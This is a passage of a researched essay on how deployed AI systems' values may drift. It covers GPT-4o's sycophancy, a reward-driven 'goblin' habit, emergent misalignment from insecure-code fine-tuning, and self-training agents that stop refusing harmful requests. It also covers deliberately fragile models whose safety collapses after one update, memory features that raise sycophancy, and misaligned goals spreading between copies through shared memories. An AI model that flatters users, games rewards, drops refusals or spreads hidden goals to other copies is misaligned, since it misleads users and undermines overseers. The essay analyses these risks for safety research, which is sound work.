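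Of the field cases, this one looks most like a change in values. The update shifted the balance between honesty and approval across many kinds of conversation. Users' reactions to earlier versions were part of the cause, although OpenAI hasn't separated their effect from that of the other changes. The mechanism is the one that researchers who study drift worry about, because ratings from ordinary use strengthened a trait that nobody had chosen. But the whole change arrived in one release, not gradually while people were using the model, so someone who thinks that only a single running system can learn will call it a bad release.

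### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The model had started to put these creatures in its metaphors.

OpenAI found the source of the models' habit of mentioning goblins after it grew worse in GPT-5.4. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as any other. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, its reward for encouraging this personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem.

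The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them. Some of the model's answers also became examples for later fine-tuning, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training and picked up the habit too, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product, Codex, to suppress it.

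This was a habit, caused by a reward the company designed rather than by feedback from users. It matters for drift because training for one setting changed behaviour in all of them, and the change carried over to a later model. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this propensity cross-contamination and think it plausible that systems with stored memories or changing weights will show it too. A reward that slightly favoured deference, which is harder to spot than a mention of goblins, could presumably spread in the same way.

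### Narrow training with broad effects

Pacchiardi and colleagues' other example is emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on examples of an assistant supplying code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

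Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the examples presented as educational, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain the change. One explanation is that the models learned to act like the sort of assistant that would give someone dangerous code without a warning.

The researchers chose this data, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary use would have the same effect. A coding assistant that trains on whatever its users accept will train on some insecure code, since users often miss the flaws, but also on a great deal of sound code. An important question for any company that trains on live traffic is how much sound code is enough to prevent the broader change.

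Self-training is closer to learning without supervision. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models from Absolute-Zero, a project in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. Every model they tested was less safe afterwards. When they repeated the training for 200 steps and checked safety every ten, safety declined gradually. A computer-using agent that trained on its own failures stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. These systems became less cautious while practising other tasks, although nobody had rewarded them for being unsafe.

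### A change that no earlier test can rule out

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that asking a model questions, however many, isn't enough to predict whether its good behaviour will survive further training.

A model with two weights that predicts w₂ × w₁ × x shows why. In one copy both weights are 1, and in another w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1, so both copies return x for every input and testing can't distinguish them. Each copy is then trained on a single example, where x is 1 and the right answer is 2, with one gradient step of size 0.01 on half the squared error. The first copy's prediction rises from 1 to 1.02, while the second's rises to 2.00 because its larger first weight makes the gradient for its second weight ten times as big. Real networks have many more weights than they need, and Bakman and colleagues prove that someone could arrange those weights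 so that one step on harmless data makes the model give a forbidden answer of that person's choosing.

They then built such models. They trained Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B to behave well as they were, but badly after one step on 32 ordinary instruction-following examples. The table gives the share of safe responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests:

| Model | Before the step | After a step on the usual examples | After a step on maths problems |
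|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| Llama trained to be fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 92.3% |
| Ordinary Mistral 7B | 85.2% | 80.9% | 78.6% |
| Mistral trained to be fragile | 94.8% | 4.4% | 85.3% |

The ordinary models hardly changed or became somewhat less safe. Only the models the researchers had deliberately made fragile collapsed. These fragile models also failed after a step on a different collection of instruction-following examples, which cut safe responses to 22.3% for Llama and 8.0% for Mistral. They mostly survived a step on maths problems, which are much less like the examples used to make them fragile. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that such fragility commonly arises in normal training, but they cite earlier work in which less extreme versions occurred. In one study, training too long on as few as ten harmless examples made a model comply with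 harmful requests.

The proof applies to tests that a developer runs before an update. Cursor tests each version of Composer after updating it, which is a sensible way to avoid the problem if the tests cover more than coding. A system that changed its own weights between tests would not have this protection.

### How memory affects honesty and refusals

Memory features leave a model's weights unchanged. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they affect the model's values or only add facts, using simulated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief. In the moral part of the test, the user defends a principle that would excuse a clearly wrong action. For instance, the user might say it is fine to keep extra change from a cashier because shops overcharge anyway. The model later has to choose between a right and a wrong action in a related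 story.

Bensal and colleagues counted how often a model that had originally chosen correctly switched to the answer that the user's belief favoured. They compared giving the model the full conversation with giving it only what one of three commercial memory systems had saved. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

| What the model received | Moral questions | Science and medical questions |
|---|---|---|
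| The full conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |
| Memories from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Memories from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |

The conversation was the same each time, so the difference comes from what the memory system kept and how it presented that information. These systems tend to save the user's opinion and leave out the assistant's objections. With Mem0, the switching rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user or pushed back. But if the user had admitted the mistake, the rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

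One can reasonably argue that no value changed here. The model may have been inclined from the start to defer to a user's recorded opinions, and the memory system gave it an opinion to defer to. When the saved belief was correct and the model had been wrong, memory corrected its moral answers 72% to 87% of the time, which fits this account. But a user who has stored a few bad opinions still gets worse moral advice than a new user, though both use a system that passed the same tests. *OP-Bench* (2026) separates accepting a user's false facts from always taking the user's side in moral dilemmas, and always taking the user's side is hard to describe as merely learning a fact about the user.

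*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller and less consistent effect among 38 people who used a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 requests each. The researchers turned the chats into memory profiles and asked several models for advice on personal conflicts. The profiles increased excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when given synthetic conversations unconnected to the user, so some of what looks like learning about a person may just be the effect of more text in the context window.

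*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure, a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models on tests of sycophancy caused by memory. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so the result shows that the weakness is widespread but doesn't measure how often memory causes sycophancy in ordinary answers.

Perhaps the most worrying result on memory comes from Shao and colleagues, who let a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a standard set of software problems three times and save the strategies it had used. They then asked it for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Because the strategies came from legitimate work, they may have made each harmful request look like one more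 programming task. The length of the added text could also be part of the cause, so it would help to repeat the test with equally long text on an unrelated subject.

This agent now permits things it used to refuse. That is value drift by the usual definition if the learner is the whole system, but not if the learner is the model, which has not changed. Deleting the notes should bring the refusals back.

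### Three ways that values could change

These results mostly concern changes that appear soon after training or after a few notes. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes three ways that an agent's goals could change over a long deployment.

Developers could lose control over how a model generalises. A company can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but an agent that learns during deployment learns from whatever its work rewards. The essay compares this with people who become less honest about their time because their employer rewards billable hours. Composer and the GPT-4o update are already mild examples of this, although in both cases the developer still chose the reward.

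An agent could also change its values by thinking about them. Suppose it starts with the aims of being helpful, harmless and honest, and notices during a difficult task that they conflict. It might decide that one always comes first. If it has memory, it could save this conclusion and start from it the next day. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls one version of this "value systematisation", in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. People do this when they move from everyday morality to utilitarianism, and others sometimes admire the results and sometimes find them appalling. The essay acknowledges that several researchers doubt whether agents will reflect on their highest goals at all, and it gives no example from a deployed product.

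Finally, values could spread between copies of a model through shared memories or shared updates. This already happens indirectly, since some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post prompts online that recreate the persona in other people's chats. A CLAUDE.md file read by several agents is a more direct channel, though people can read the file too.

The three could reinforce one another. For example, an agent might pick up a bad tendency from its work, turn it into a general principle by reflecting on it, and save the principle where other copies will read it.

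### Whether repeated changes add up

The drift hypothesis that Clymer and colleagues explore doesn't depend on any one of these routes. It predicts that a system will become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for good behaviour, as long as their tests are unreliable and stay the same. This is because there may be many more ways to seem aligned than to be aligned. If so, random changes that pass the tests will tend to move the system away from its original values.

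They also simulated a population of 10,000 agents. At each step some agents became misaligned, and the developer replaced those it could detect. Agents that drifted quickly soon disappeared, so the survivors drifted more slowly, and alignment fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of steps doubled. If it fell five percentage points between steps 100 and 200, it would fall another five between steps 200 and 400. With a different starting mix of agents, misalignment built up much faster.

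A single line of checkpoints has no population to select from. Suppose one update in 1,000 adds a lasting bad tendency that the tests miss. After 1,000 updates, there is a 63% chance that this has happened at least once. Composer could reach 1,000 updates in about seven months at its fastest pace, if Cursor never went back to the original weights. Nobody has measured the true rate, and if it is one in a million, the chance after 1,000 updates is only 0.1%.

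Clymer and colleagues think their hypothesis is probably false for current agents. One reason is that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's written reasoning seems mostly benign, even though the model received no training to be harmless or honest. They also observe that most known misalignment looks like a character from the training data or a behaviour that training rewarded, rather than a goal that arose by chance.

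### Misalignment that spreads between copies

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research thinks companies should plan for such changes now. Its *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a model could pass its tests honestly and still adopt a dangerous long-term goal later, perhaps when someone gives it an unusually ambitious task. A model with such a goal has a reason to pass it on to other copies of itself, because they could then help. It might leave messages in a shared codebase, or tamper with the memory files and instructions that other copies read.

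The memetic spread of misaligned values doesn't require continual learning in the weights. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* described the risk as speculative and without clear examples. Redwood's main precedent is the period when Grok often called itself MechaHitler on X, which Redwood attributes to a character trait spreading through the model's public posts. Redwood considers deliberate spread quite unlikely for current models because they aren't reliable or stealthy enough.

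Redwood compared the risk reports that companies had published with models up to Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5. Only Anthropic's report on Mythos discussed misalignment spreading in deployment, and its overall assessment didn't reflect that discussion. Redwood wants companies to treat spread between copies as a separate risk in these reports and to explain why a model's motives should stay the same throughout deployment. This seems a modest request, since a company that believes its model can't drift could give its reasons in a page or two.

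### Whether these are just ordinary training errors

A sceptic could accept all the field cases and still see nothing new in them. On this view, engineers designed a reward badly, the model learned the behaviour that was rewarded, and the company noticed and fixed it. The sceptic would add that ordinary tests are enough to deal with the problem, and that talk of drifting values makes it sound more mysterious than it is.

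The diagnosis is largely right, since a faulty reward explains Composer's tricks and the goblins, and probably much of GPT-4o's flattery. But an ordinary training error can still change a model's values, and if the reward comes from users, deployment causes that change. The error is also more likely to happen again because it is ordinary.

The claim about tests is weaker. GPT-4o passed OpenAI's pre-release tests despite its flattery, which OpenAI recognised only after release. OpenAI noticed the goblins in November 2025 but did not trace them to their source until GPT-5.4, months later. Cursor caught the fall in Composer's editing rate by monitoring the product. Monitoring after release evidently works, but these changes were visible, affected many users at once and were easy to reverse. A change that made one customer's assistant slightly less honest would have none of these advantages.

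A commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* offers a better reason for calm. The commenter argues that selecting which text memories survive is a weaker and more benign pressure than reinforcement learning, and that much the same features of a model would make dangerous goals likely under both. If intensive training hasn't produced a power-seeking model, text memories probably won't either. The commenter expects sloppy work and reward hacking to spread first. The essay's author replies that a deployed agent has a continuing project to protect, which gives it more reason to preserve its goals than it had in training. Both could be right, because the commenter's argument is strongest for agents with readable notes and fixed weights, and the author is thinking partly of agents that learn on the job.

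### What today's systems can answer

The essay *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* states that continual learning largely doesn't exist yet in language models, but many of the experiments it suggests need only existing models and memory files. Researchers could train a model to pursue different goals in different settings, then put it in a setting where both goals apply and see which one it pursues. They could ask a model to revise a list of principles, give the result to a fresh copy, and repeat until the copies stop making changes. They could also study how ideas spread among agents that share text memories, including the many OpenClaw agents already in use.

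Companies could answer other questions from their own records, even if their systems don't learn well. Cursor could give every Composer checkpoint the same few hundred questions about honesty and harmful requests, and compare the results with those of a version trained only in simulation. If refusals fell only in the live version, that would be good evidence that users' reactions caused the drop. A company with a memory feature could, with users' permission, test its model with a year of someone's real notes, with no notes, and with a stranger's notes of the same length.

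Today's products can't show whether small changes keep accumulating over thousands of updates, because companies intervene too soon. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o within days, and Cursor appears to have started again from the original open model for Composer 2.5. They also can't show whether an agent's own reflections would change its goals over months of work, or how values would spread through shared memories that people can't read. Evaluators can write a large artificial memory, but they can't easily reproduce one in which each entry grew out of months of earlier decisions. To find out, someone would have to let a system learn for months without correcting it, which would be reasonable with a small model in a closed laboratory but not with a product.
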